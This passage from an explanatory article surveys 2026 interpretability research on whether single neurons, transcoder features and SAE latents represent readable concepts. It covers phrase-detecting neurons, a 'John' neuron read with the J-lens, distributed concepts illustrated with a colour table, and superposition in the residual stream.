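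Descriptions often fail when they have to cover more than the clearest cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a rule for 79% of randomly chosen SAE latents, but only 26% passed a test on new examples. The choice of text matters too. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asked Goodfire to test its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and odd words known to make models behave strangely. These requests are reasonable because people who want to monitor a model care most about its behaviour in unusual situations.

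Other researchers had broader objections to the original essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The experiments published in November partly address Potts's objection. Hilton's point still holds, because labelling the parts of a model doesn't explain how they produce its behaviour.

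### Specific phrases and rediscovered neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons are clearly inadequate for representing two-word phrases. They tested 1,500 phrases like Gurnee and colleagues' "social security" example. The best neuron for each phrase distinguished texts that contained it from texts that didn't almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that activated this neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

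At the same time, many transcoder features closely matched single neurons. In 13 publicly available transcoders, the researchers looked for features whose input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. Such a match would almost never happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 6–37% of all features but 58–83% of all activations. They were much rarer in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had also found more polysemantic neurons.

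Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these features correspond reliably to something in the original layer. Their evidence for this is strongest in narrow transcoders. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In one with a million features, 22,000 had a close match, but only 10,500 of those matched a neuron. The other 11,500 may reflect real structure that involves several neurons, although they were active much less often.

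### What a neuron adds

A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs because it has the same useful effect in each case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active when the text is about either a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention John.

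This is similar to the difference between a filter and a pattern. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing vector is the change it makes. The John neuron's inputs suggest two meanings, but its output suggests only one. It adds "John" through its negative pole, by subtracting its outgoing vector.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. The J-lens measures how small changes at a layer affect later results, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions produce very noisy values, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version mostly discards.

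Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still respond to different kinds of input at different times, so this result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind. The lens is also unlikely to help much with concepts that have no word. The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

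Recalling a fact, by contrast, involves many neurons, and researchers usually have to change a lot of them before the model gets the fact wrong. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, which can combine many neurons. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

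### One job each, many neurons per concept

Readable neurons and distributed concepts are compatible. Suppose one neuron is active for warm colours and another for colours from red to purple.

| Colour | Neuron A: warm colours | Neuron B: red to purple | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Orange | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Purple | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron has one simple description, because it responds to a natural range of neighbouring colours. Red is where the two ranges overlap, so neither neuron identifies red on its own. To detect red, a later neuron must add their activations and apply a threshold of about 1.5. In the mixed code for coloured shapes, by contrast, neuron A was on for green and red, an arbitrary pair.

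*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found similar overlaps between SAE latents. One latent responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs such as "arrange" and "sort". The words that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting, attaching or removing things, a clear concept that neither latent represented by itself. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that even models trained to be readable spread abstract concepts over many units, although they represent features of particular words with single units.

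Overlaps also help explain how a model could recognise more names than it has neurons, an ability that Gurnee and colleagues took as an argument for superposition. If each person corresponds to a set of three active neurons, such as "John", "apostle" and "writer", a thousand neurons can form about 166 million different sets. Most of these people would not need a direction of their own. Olah calls this composition, and it has limits because a layer that represents several people at once could confuse their properties.

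### Which claims about vectors are unaffected?

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each layer has 14,336 neurons, all writing to a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, their outgoing vectors couldn't all be at right angles to each other. Steering vectors often come from the residual stream, so interference can affect them no matter how readable the neurons are.

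The other two causes of mixed vectors can occur even when every neuron is readable. The calculation that produced the contrastive vector (2, −1, −1) for red started with colour codes at right angles, which a layer with one perfect neuron per colour would also have. The model with seven numbers had a separate neuron for each colour and shape, but its difference of means for red still included triangles when only triangles could be red. Readable neurons don't make binding easier either, since the neurons for red, blue, square and circle all switch on for both arrangements of a two-object scene.

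However, readable neurons would make it easier to see which concepts a vector mixes. If the vector for red comes from a layer of neurons and has a large entry for a neuron known to detect triangles, the researcher can see the mixture without training an SAE. This works if the vector is a difference of means, but in a classifier's vector the same entry might only cancel noise.
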